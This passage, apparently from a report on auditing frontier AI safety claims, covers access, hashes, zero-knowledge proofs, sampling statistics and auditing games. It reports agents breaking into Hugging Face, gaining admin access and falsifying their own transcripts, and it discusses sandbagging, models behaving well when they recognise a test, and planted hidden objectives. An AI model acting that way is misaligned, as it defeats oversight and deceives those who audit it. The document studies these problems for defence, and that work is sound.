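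Companies have given outside testers more access to some of their safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have given government testers in the United States and Britain several versions of their filters, along with the filters' scores and known weaknesses. In March 2026, a METR employee completed a three-week attack on part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. The employee-level access that Anthropic gave METR in the autumn goes further than AL1 on documents and staff.

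### Protecting the company's secrets

Developers worry that outsiders could leak model weights, trade secrets or instructions for causing harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and first show that they can protect it. Even with limited access, researchers have shown how to work out details of a model's size and design from its output probabilities. An auditor with several clients could also carry ideas from one to another.

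Attackers also target auditors. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits, as METR (2026) later disclosed. In May, METR saw attackers probing its systems and trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data. The consequences were limited, but an attacker who stole a key to an unreleased model without safeguards could do far more damage.

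An auditor can reduce the risk of leaks by limiting what its own staff know. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers testing a model can see its replies. METR also had a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which means outside accountants had checked the design of its security controls at a single point in time. A Type II report would give developers better evidence because it covers how well the controls worked over several months.

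The Forum's principle is reasonable if the auditor has a say in what is necessary. Otherwise, the company could withhold the one record that would refute its claim and call it a trade secret. Several arrangements let auditors see more without taking secrets away:

- **Remote access.** The auditor sends tests to the company's servers and gets back the results, so the weights never leave. Casper and colleagues warn that some results could help someone reconstruct the weights, so the parties need a way to settle disputes over particular requests.
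- **On-site work and company devices.** The auditor reads sensitive material in a controlled room or on a laptop that the company monitors. This makes copying harder, but the company may see which documents interest the auditor.
- **Split teams.** A few auditors see the secret material and share only their conclusions with colleagues. The drawback is that one person may see a suspicious training run and another a related incident without either noticing the connection.
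- **Secure enclaves.** A protected part of a processor runs the auditor's test on the company's model. Neither side can see the other's material.

Irregular, an AI security company, describes how a hardware enclave can decrypt data and model weights while keeping them hidden from anyone outside it. For an audit, the model's developer would load its encrypted model and the auditor its encrypted test questions. The hardware would decrypt both, run the test and release only the results the parties had agreed to share. The auditor's questions would stay secret, so the developer couldn't train its next model to pass them.

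OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried using enclaves with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. According to Brundage and colleagues, they used Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties still have to be online at the same time. Enclaves are therefore promising for testing models, but they don't help with interviews, and nobody has shown that they work for a full audit of a frontier model.

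Casper and colleagues argue that, with suitable contracts and penalties, auditors need not pose a greater risk of leaks than employees, whom rival companies regularly try to hire. This is persuasive for trade secrets, but a single leak of model weights or weapons-related information could do irreversible harm, so the stricter arrangements are worth the added burden.

### When the company refuses

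Sometimes an auditor can't get what it needs even from a cooperative company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, after the hack, METR argued investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. But METR's team could not run the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. METR recorded this in its report and listed the questions it had not investigated, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have acted worse in other circumstances.

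International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 705 sets rules for financial auditors when evidence is missing. If managers withhold something important, the auditor asks them to reconsider, raises the matter with the board and looks for the evidence elsewhere. If the auditor still can't get it and judges that the possible effect is important but confined to one area, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which states that the accounts are fair except for whatever the missing evidence might have shown. If the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor resigns or declines to give an opinion.

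An AI auditor could follow the same steps. Suppose a company claims that it monitored every training run for six months but withholds one month's logs. The auditor could give a conclusion about the other five months and state prominently that one month's logs are missing. If the company withheld the list of runs, the auditor could try to rebuild it from computing bills. If that didn't work, the auditor would have to decline to give a conclusion, because it couldn't tell what share of the runs the logs covered.

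Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite ISA 705, but under that standard auditors can give an adverse opinion, a conclusion that the accounts are wrong, only if they have evidence of that.

A company's refusal to give auditors access is stronger evidence that its claim is false if companies rarely refuse when their claims are true. Suppose 20% of claims are false, and companies refuse access for 50% of false claims and 10% of true ones. A refusal then raises the chance that the claim is false from 20% to about 56%. If companies instead refuse access for 40% of true claims, because they have real secrets to protect, a refusal raises the chance only to about 24%. Auditors can make refusals more informative by agreeing with the company, before the audit starts, on a list of records and secure ways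 to view them. The company could raise any genuine confidentiality concerns then, and would have less excuse for refusing later.

Brundage and colleagues also want independent mediators to settle disputes quickly, so that a company can't stall until the audit's time runs out. Without a legal right of access, an auditor can put pressure on a company mainly by making its refusals public. The contract should therefore guarantee that the auditor may publish what it asked for and what it did not get.

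## Confirming that the evidence is genuine and complete

An auditor with good access can still test something other than what people use. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (US Environmental Protection Agency, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). The official tests did not expose the software. Regulators began to investigate after West Virginia University researchers raised questions about the cars' emissions, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015 (California Air Resources Board, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). It later pleaded guilty to three crimes and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

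In April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot replies. The version Meta submitted had "Experimental" in its name. When LMArena tested the standard version, it came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Scores on the ranking are often close together, so 30 places may exaggerate the difference in quality. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the submitted version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

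The Meta model that was tested differed from the public one, so an auditor could have caught the substitution by checking whether the two versions matched. That check would have missed Volkswagen's cheating, because the cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road. To catch a system that behaves differently under test, as a sandbagging model does, an auditor has to compare its test results with its behaviour in ordinary use.

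Company records raise two further problems. Somebody may have altered them, or the company may have handed over only some of them.

### Is this the deployed model?

The simplest identity check uses a hash, a short string that changes if anything in a file changes. The company publishes a hash of the model's weights when the audit begins. The auditor computes the hash of the file under test, and later of the file on the servers that customers use. If all three hashes match, the weights are identical.

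Hashes can differ even when the company has done nothing wrong. Companies often quantise a model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory, and the smaller file has a different hash. The auditor then has to find out whether the change affected safety. The weights are only part of the product, so the company should also publish hashes of the filters, standing instructions and settings.

An outsider can't compute the hash of a file on a company's server, so a dishonest company could report the right hash while running another model. Hardware attestation makes this harder. When the server starts, a protected part of the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the audited version. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025)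 describes this as a promising route to proof that slows the model less than cryptographic methods do, but it works only if the company adopts suitable hardware. The auditor must also trust the manufacturer and get signatures from every server that handles customers, because the company could otherwise attest ten servers and send most of its traffic to others.

### Comparing how the models behave

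Auditors can compare the audited version of a model with the public product by asking both the same questions many times, which requires no special hardware. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) applies this method to companies that resell access to models. The questions can be as simple as asking for a letter, a number or a colour, because models differ in how often they give each answer.

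In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) spent $34.44 collecting one-word answers from 165 models to prompts such as a request for a random number between 1 and 100. Using the full set of questions to check a model's identity gave an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at one setting the method wrongly rejected the genuine model 7.3% of the time and wrongly accepted a different model equally often. With about 120 questions, the rate was 10.6%.

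Even the lower rate would produce many false alarms. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 services, of which 200 run the wrong model. The test would catch about 185 of these but also flag about 58 honest services, so nearly a quarter of its alarms would be false. An alarm therefore justifies asking the company for hashes and server records, but does not prove substitution.

Model substitution seems to be common among companies that host other developers' models. Bruckner cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. Nobody has shown that frontier developers do the same with their own models, but they update them often.

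Small changes to a model are much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their quantised versions, and the classifiers did no better than chance, whereas earlier work had reported about 98% accuracy in telling unrelated models apart. A company could also recognise an auditor's standard questions and send only those to the genuine model, so auditors should write new questions and ask them through ordinary customer accounts. Bruckner had to exclude models that always reason before answering, because the method requires an immediate answer. This rules out some of the models that most need auditing.

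A company might also send only some of its traffic to a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this that takes 200 requests and less than $0.16 in usage charges. When a tenth of the replies came from another model, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest services. An auditor could run the test three times and act only if at least two runs raised an alarm. If the runs were independent, this would catch about 77% of such substitutions and wrongly flag about 1.4% of honest services.

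*API-TAIL* scores each reply with a copy of the claimed model, so outsiders can use it only on models with public weights. *DiFR* (2025), which checks replies by recomputing them, has the same limitation. An auditor of a closed model would have to run such tests on the company's own servers.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a secret model achieved a stated score without revealing the weights. The auditor does not have to trust the company's hardware or software, only the mathematics and the program that checks the proof. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, developed a version in which the score measures how well a model predicts text that the auditor chose. It works as follows:

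1. The company discloses the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers, and publishes a commitment to its weights. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because nobody can read the weights from it and the company can't change them afterwards.
2. The auditor chooses the test text. Choosing it after the commitment prevents the company from preparing a special model for the test.
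3. The company runs the committed model on the text and calculates the score. It also produces a proof, which is a piece of data that it could not feasibly create if the score were false.
4. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment, the architecture, the text and the score.

Liang and colleagues report that producing a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover only some of the model's operations. Checking a proof for a passage of 512 tokens takes less than half a second.

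Frontier models are probably much larger. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, proving each passage would take almost three hours for a trillion-parameter model. A million-token record of an AI agent's work contains nearly 2,000 such passages, so proving them one after another would take more than seven months. These estimates may be too high, since proving time grew more slowly than model size between the models tested, but proofs for long agent tasks still look impractical.

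Proofs are more useful for spot checks. Suppose a company commits to its model and publishes 10,000 test results, and the auditor then picks 59 at random for the company to prove. If the company had invented at least 5% of the results, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, producing 59 proofs at 131 seconds each would take just over two hours. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves each layer of a model separately and links the proofs together, is also meant for sampled checks and audits after the fact.

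The company sees the auditor's questions because it has to run the model on them. The auditor can use each question only once, or run the test in a secure enclave.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that a valid proof shows only that some set of weights matching the commitment produced the output, so the auditor still has to establish that customers get a model with those weights. The proof may not cover filters and tools either. Proving that a score is true also doesn't make up for a poor test. If a biology test is too easy to distinguish a novice's knowledge from an expert's, a proven score of 40% still doesn't show which the model has.

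### Are these the real records?

An auditor can check some test records by rerunning the test. For example, the auditor might choose 50 logged answers at random and watch the company rerun those prompts on the same model. Models usually pick each word partly by chance, so the company also has to disclose how it made those picks. *DiFR* notes that models produce text for a few dollars per million tokens, so rerunning a small sample costs very little.

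Auditors can't check records of real events, such as approvals and incidents, by rerunning the events. A tamper-evident log makes later changes to these records detectable. Each new entry includes a hash of the previous one, so anybody who alters an old entry also has to alter every entry after it. If the company sends the latest hash to an outsider every day, it can't rewrite entries from earlier days without creating a mismatch. But someone could still write a false entry or never log the event.

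Where possible, the auditor should extract the records directly from the system that created them. If an employee prepares a spreadsheet instead, the auditor has to trust both the original records and the employee's selection.

### Finding what the company left out

Suppose a developer carried out 100 training runs and claims that it monitored all of them. It gives the auditor a list of only 90, all of which it did monitor. The auditor would find no failures whether it checked 20 of the listed runs or all 90, because no sample from the list can include the ten missing runs.

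To find omitted runs, the auditor has to choose runs from a separate source and look for them on the company's list, as with a ballot inventory. If the separate source is complete and the list omits a tenth of the runs, a random sample of 29 runs from that source has about a 95% chance of including at least one that is missing from the list.

Missing test results can mislead an auditor even if every published result is genuine. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4, and that developers did not have to publish every score. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models also compete on the ranking, but the statistical problem is real. If 27 equally good models were each scored with a typical random error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.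 An auditor would need all 27 scores to notice this.

For training runs, the best separate source is usually the company's record of who used its computing chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, or 72 million chip-hours over 30 days. The listed training runs, customer traffic and other known work account for 60 million, and idle time and repairs for another 7 million. The remaining 5 million are enough to run 10,000 chips for about three weeks, so the company needs to explain them.

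Small runs are easier to hide. If the accounts are accurate to within 1%, somebody could use 1,000 chips for the whole month without creating a noticeable gap. That might be more than enough to fine-tune a model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Other sources can help:

| Source | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bills from cloud providers | Rented computing that the company did not list | Work on the company's own chips |
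| Electricity records | A busy data centre that the accounts show as idle | What the chips were doing |
| Staff reports | Projects left out of the official records | Anything that few employees know about or dare to mention |
| Tamper-evident logs | Entries that somebody later changed or deleted | Events that nobody logged |

Bills and electricity records are valuable because another business issues them and would have to cooperate in any deception. If each chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, 10,000 chips draw about 15 megawatts, which should be visible on a meter. But these records are imprecise and may not reveal what the chips were doing, since the same chips could draw similar power while serving customers.

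When other records suggest that something is missing, staff can explain the gap. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to both computing allocations and interviews. For example, an auditor who finds 5 million unexplained chip-hours can ask the engineers who were working that month what they were training.

### How METR checked OpenAI's records

METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good example of a completeness check. METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so it had to request data. OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and also supplied a separate record of the messages agents had left for each other on an unauthorised message board.

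METR drew 100 of those messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR found the transcripts for only three of them. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six. OpenAI then searched for the transcripts of about 300 messages about the attack and found 25% of them. Allowing for matches the search missed, the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

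METR had already proposed collecting a broader set. OpenAI at first preferred to publish with the gap disclosed, saying that reconstructing the full data would take substantial extra time. But when it sent METR the 30% estimate, it also offered a fuller set.

To check the final set of about 1,300 transcripts, METR drew another 100 messages and traced 93 of them to the exact actions that produced them. For six others it found only a likely author, often because part of the transcript was missing, and for the last one it found no author. METR concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. With a sample of 100, random error alone gives a range of about 86% to 97%.

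METR did not learn that agents had falsified parts of their own records until it had the fuller set. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries. The falsifications METR found were all small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler changes.

The 90% figure covers only the main message board during one week. Agents also communicated elsewhere, though METR's scans suggested that those messages were a small minority of the relevant ones. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* noted that the wider incident lasted about two months. OpenAI's own report covered the whole period, but in less depth.

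OpenAI supplied both sets of records. Comparing them showed that the transcripts were poorly selected, but could not have shown that the same episode had been removed from both. METR saw no sign of such removal, and OpenAI stated that it had not redacted the transcripts. The agents might also have changed the message record, because they had gained administrator access to the system that held it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR thought this unlikely.

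Hugging Face was a more independent source. It reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, which matched the transcripts. A fuller audit could compare the victim's server logs with the transcripts action by action.

METR used AI agents running on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of its reading. Sol was also one of the models under investigation, as copies of it made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. Sol overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and, in another case, invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to accept the investigated agents' own view of what they had done, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told reporters that the analysis was "very credulous". METR found no case of Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

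Future investigators will probably need AI help too. They could measure the AI's reliability by planting transcripts with known falsifications among the real ones. If it found only 30 of 50, it would probably be missing many real cases as well. They could also have a second developer's model read the same transcripts. If OpenAI refused to send its records to a competitor, investigators could run an open-weight model on OpenAI's own servers, provided the model was capable enough to follow the transcripts.

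## Designing tests that a false safety claim would fail

Suppose a company claims that its model gives a harmful answer to fewer than 1% of ordinary requests. An auditor sends the model 300 real requests drawn at random and gets no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of this is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 clean trials, this upper limit is about 1%, or 10,000 harmful answers in a million uses, so the claim only just passes.

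Rarer failures need more trials. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 uses, the auditor needs about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Each failure that turns up also raises the number of trials needed to support the claim:

| Failures seen | Trials needed to support "below 1%" | Trials needed to support "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
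| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

The auditor has to choose the number of trials in advance. Adding trials until the result looks good requires a special stopping rule, like the one in ballot polling.

These figures also hold only if the trials are independent. An auditor who sends 30 prompts ten times each gets 300 replies, but replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. The effective number of trials is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the total number of replies, *m* is the number of replies per prompt, and *ρ* is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 replies are equivalent to only about 55 independent trials, and the failure rate could be more than 5%.

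### When random trials mislead

Testing random prompts reveals little about attackers, who search for the rare prompt that works. An auditor can instead treat each attacker as one trial, giving skilled teams a fixed budget and recording whether any get past the safeguard. Even if ten independent teams all fail, up to 26% of similar teams could still succeed, at 95% confidence. One success may be enough to do great harm, because the attacker can publish the method.

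Random trials also mislead when the test differs from real use. Suppose the auditor runs 3,000 clean trials with short questions, but 10% of real use consists of long tasks in which the model works as an agent. The rule of three limits the failure rate to 0.1% only for the short questions. If the model failed every long task, its overall failure rate could be just over 10%. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of a test.

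An auditor can reduce this problem by drawing test cases from records of real use and reporting results separately for each kind of use. For a model that nobody has used yet, the auditor has to rely on records from an earlier model and should check the results again after release.

### Deciding what counts before seeing the results

The auditor should fix the threshold, the scoring method and the number of trials before the test. Suppose a model is above a danger threshold, and the company could score the test in five reasonable ways, each with an independent 20% chance of putting the model below the threshold. If the company can choose the scoring method after seeing the results, it has a 67% chance of finding at least one that lets the model pass.

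The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write, review and approve their experiments, and even draft their reports, before they start work on the model. The network is a group of government bodies from ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) shows why auditors should choose the rule for judging a test before they see the results. Liu and Yang planted flaws in models that predict how stroke patients will fare, then asked GPT-6 Astra to find the problems. They expected at most 10% of the problems it reported to fail a check against the model, but 60% did. On later review, most of the failed reports turned out to describe real but small irregularities, and only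 15% of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. Both figures are informative, but if Liu and Yang had chosen the rule after seeing the results, they could have published only the 15%.

The rule should also allow for chance. If the threshold is 20% and a model scores 15% on 100 questions, its true success rate could be about 22%, so the auditor can't yet confirm that it is below the threshold. The same score on 400 questions gives an upper limit of about 18%, so the claim passes. This gives a company a reason to allow more testing, because a small test is more likely to leave its claim unconfirmed.

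Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. One solution is to agree in advance on the ability to be tested and the threshold, but keep the questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified was for some time a standard test of programming ability. It consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects. The model has to change the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. To build the set in 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidates.

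OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. Others checked for features that the description did not specify.

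These faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the set, so an honest solver would struggle to score much above 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, but now labels the test "Flawed".

Developers had also trained their models on some of the problems and solutions, because the projects are public. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning used information from the project's later release notes.

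Tests that reject correct work can make a model's score too low, and leaked questions or answers can make it too high. If a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, the faulty tests are the greater danger because they make a false claim more likely to pass. Leaks are the greater danger when a high score supports the claim, as in a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

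OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete work. OpenAI acknowledges that such flaws can distort safety cases, since it uses test results to decide whether to release models.

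An auditor who relies on a public benchmark should inspect its questions. A good place to start is with the questions that strong models fail and those that models unexpectedly get right. Private questions are better protected against leaks, but outsiders can't judge their quality. Canada's AI safety institute argues in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as questions about weapons. An auditor could also publish questions once it has replaced them.

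### Drawing out the most a model can do

A low score may mean only that the tester did not try hard enough. In February 2026, Epoch AI improved its setup for SWE-bench Verified, including the software that gives models their tools and instructions, the test environment, and the usage limits. The same models scored significantly higher when retested. If the test had measured a dangerous ability, the earlier scores would have been falsely reassuring.

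To test a claim that a model lacks an ability, the auditor should put in at least as much effort as the attacker the claim describes. In the earlier example of a precise claim, the attackers were novices with four weeks and $5,000. NPR reported that SecureBio had only four business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, one fewer than it had agreed on with OpenAI, and reduced the scope of its work.

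Auditors can also skew a score by adjusting their prompts until the model does well on particular questions. The score may then reflect those questions more than the model's general ability. The network recommends using two to five questions for initial exploration, then improving prompts on 70% to 80% of the rest and reporting results only on the remaining 20% to 30%.

Splitting the test questions between refining the prompts and the final measurement can leave the final result imprecise. If a test has 100 questions and the auditor saves 25 for the end, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. With 400 final questions, the margin falls to about 5 points. An auditor with few questions may therefore gain more from writing new ones than from refining the prompts.

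### Human comparison groups and repeat tests

A human comparison group, like the search-engine users in the earlier example, has to be larger than evaluators might expect. If 10% of people succeed at the task with a search engine and 20% succeed with the model, the auditor needs about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 50 in each group, the chance is much lower, and a finding of "no significant difference" would be poor evidence that the model is harmless.

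Repeating a sample of the company's own tests takes less work than designing new ones, and it can expose invented results, mistakes in the set-up and selective reporting of favourable runs. If the company reports a 12% failure rate on 200 questions and the auditor finds 18% on another 200 of the same kind, the difference could be due to chance, but a gap of 15 points would need another explanation.

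The auditor should repeat some tests exactly and others with new questions of the same kind. If the model matches its reported score on the old questions but does much worse on the new ones, it has probably seen the old ones in training. Matching the reported score on both sets would show that the company ran its test properly.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell when someone is testing them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate overall, and each company's newest model in the study was more accurate than its older ones. Developers have since released more capable models,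 which are probably even better at recognizing tests.

A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test can make an audit much weaker. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of real sessions but recognises 90% of the auditor's sessions as tests and behaves perfectly in those. The auditor will see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of sessions and will need about 3,000 sessions instead of 300 to have a 95% chance of catching it. If the model recognises every test, running more sessions will not help.

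Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, but not whether models think about being tested unprompted or act on it. Auditors can look for remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training. Models that do not write out their reasoning voice these suspicions less than 1% of the time, though they may still recognise tests.

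Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the part of a model's activations linked to test recognition changed its safety-related behaviour. Both findings could be right, because what a model writes about a test may not reliably show what drives its behaviour.

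Sandbagging is harder to detect, because a low score alone doesn't show that a model underperformed deliberately. Mallen told NPR there is now strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. But Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching. Mallen's conclusion depends partly on the kind of tests Selsam doubts.

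The network advises evaluators to report any suspicions the model voices and discuss how these might affect the results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model voiced such suspicions too often for the results to be reliable. This resembles a financial auditor's refusal to give an opinion when important evidence is missing, and it is more useful to readers than a clean result that the evaluator does not trust.

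Auditors can also try to make tests harder to recognise by building them from real records, then using a tool such as *EvalDetectBench* to find the ones that models still identify easily. With access to a model's internals, auditors can suppress its recognition of tests and see whether it behaves differently. Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to behave differently under test, and the model then behaved during tests as it did with real users. Logs of ordinary use provide a further check, but may contain few of the high-stakes situations that auditors care about most.

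### Measuring auditors with planted flaws

Auditors seldom learn what they missed. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that when a model develops a flaw by itself, the correct finding is often unknown. Researchers therefore train a known flaw into a model, hide it from the auditors, and count how often the auditors find it. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring how likely an AI audit is to detect a flaw.

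In 2025, Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of earning high scores from the automated system that graded its answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams with different levels of access investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. This was encouraging, but four teams are too few to establish a success rate, since three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

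*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game organised by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on at least one test, and the team could restore their full ability to prove they had it. The other three were honest, but the team could give them odd habits to attract suspicion. A second team of three or four people had to identify the two sandbaggers.

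In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They accused all three honest models and one of the two sandbaggers, and considered only the other sandbagger fit to deploy. Their accusations were right 25% of the time, while picking models at random would be right 40% of the time.

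In the second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one honest model, but reversed their correct verdict on the other sandbagger and ended with two of five correct. They ran out of time to train that sandbagger on the kind of task where it was underperforming, and later analysis suggested that they would probably have caught it with that training.

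The most useful finding was that training a sandbagging model on a single correct example of a task restored its full performance on that task. Honest models sometimes improved as well, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. But an auditor who wants to know the most a model can do can use the higher score without proving intent. This method requires permission to fine-tune the model, and correct examples are hard to write for open-ended work such as research. A model that strategically resisted training might also be harder to restore to full performance.

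*AuditBench* tested many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of an open-weight model, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses at what had been planted. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

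The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which had another AI model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that inspect a model's internals helped with some targets, but less than the best prompting tools did. The right tool could make a large difference for a particular target. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary chat, but found it in 15 of 16 attempts with a tool that got the model to imitate its users.

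The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, averaging 51.3% across all the tools for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest. At the lower rate, auditors who examined the 1,000 claims in the earlier example would miss 156 of the 200 false ones. Even if they reported everything they found, about 16% of the claims that passed would be false, compared with 20% before the audit. A real auditor would probably do worse, because nobody could act on ten guesses when nine are wrong. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger investigator might find more.

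Liu and Yang used a much stronger auditor, GPT-6 Astra, on a simpler problem. They planted 24 flaws in copies of their stroke models, such as a risk factor that worked in reverse, and mixed the copies with eight clean models. GPT-6 Astra could only send in patient data and read the predictions. It audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of the flawed copies, or 96%. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the result is effectively 23 of 24 flaws, and the true rate could be as low as 80%.

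An auditor should not expect the same success with a chatbot. The stroke models had just 25 inputs and output a number, so the investigator could vary one input at a time and measure the effect. Nobody can do this for every conversation people might have with a language model. The many false or trivial reports are another reason for caution, since human auditors would have had to check each one.

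### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

An audit's success rate at finding planted flaws is useful only if natural flaws are about as hard to find. Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training a finished model further on that one behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw added this way may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a flaw is planted in a model affects how easily it can be found. They used 61 small models and three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted seven training methods so that each quirk appeared about equally often, but tools that inspect a model's internals still did far better on some versions than on others. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them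 into part of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise. Tests that use the usual kind of planted flaw may therefore overstate how well these tools would find natural ones.

A test model can also make a tool look worse than it would on an undamaged model, because planting a flaw can damage the rest of the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that the altered models' conversation scores in one published collection fell to 85.7% of the original model's, and their written reasoning became easy to tell apart from the original's. In 19 of the models with harmless quirks, one common tool for reading a model's internals worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

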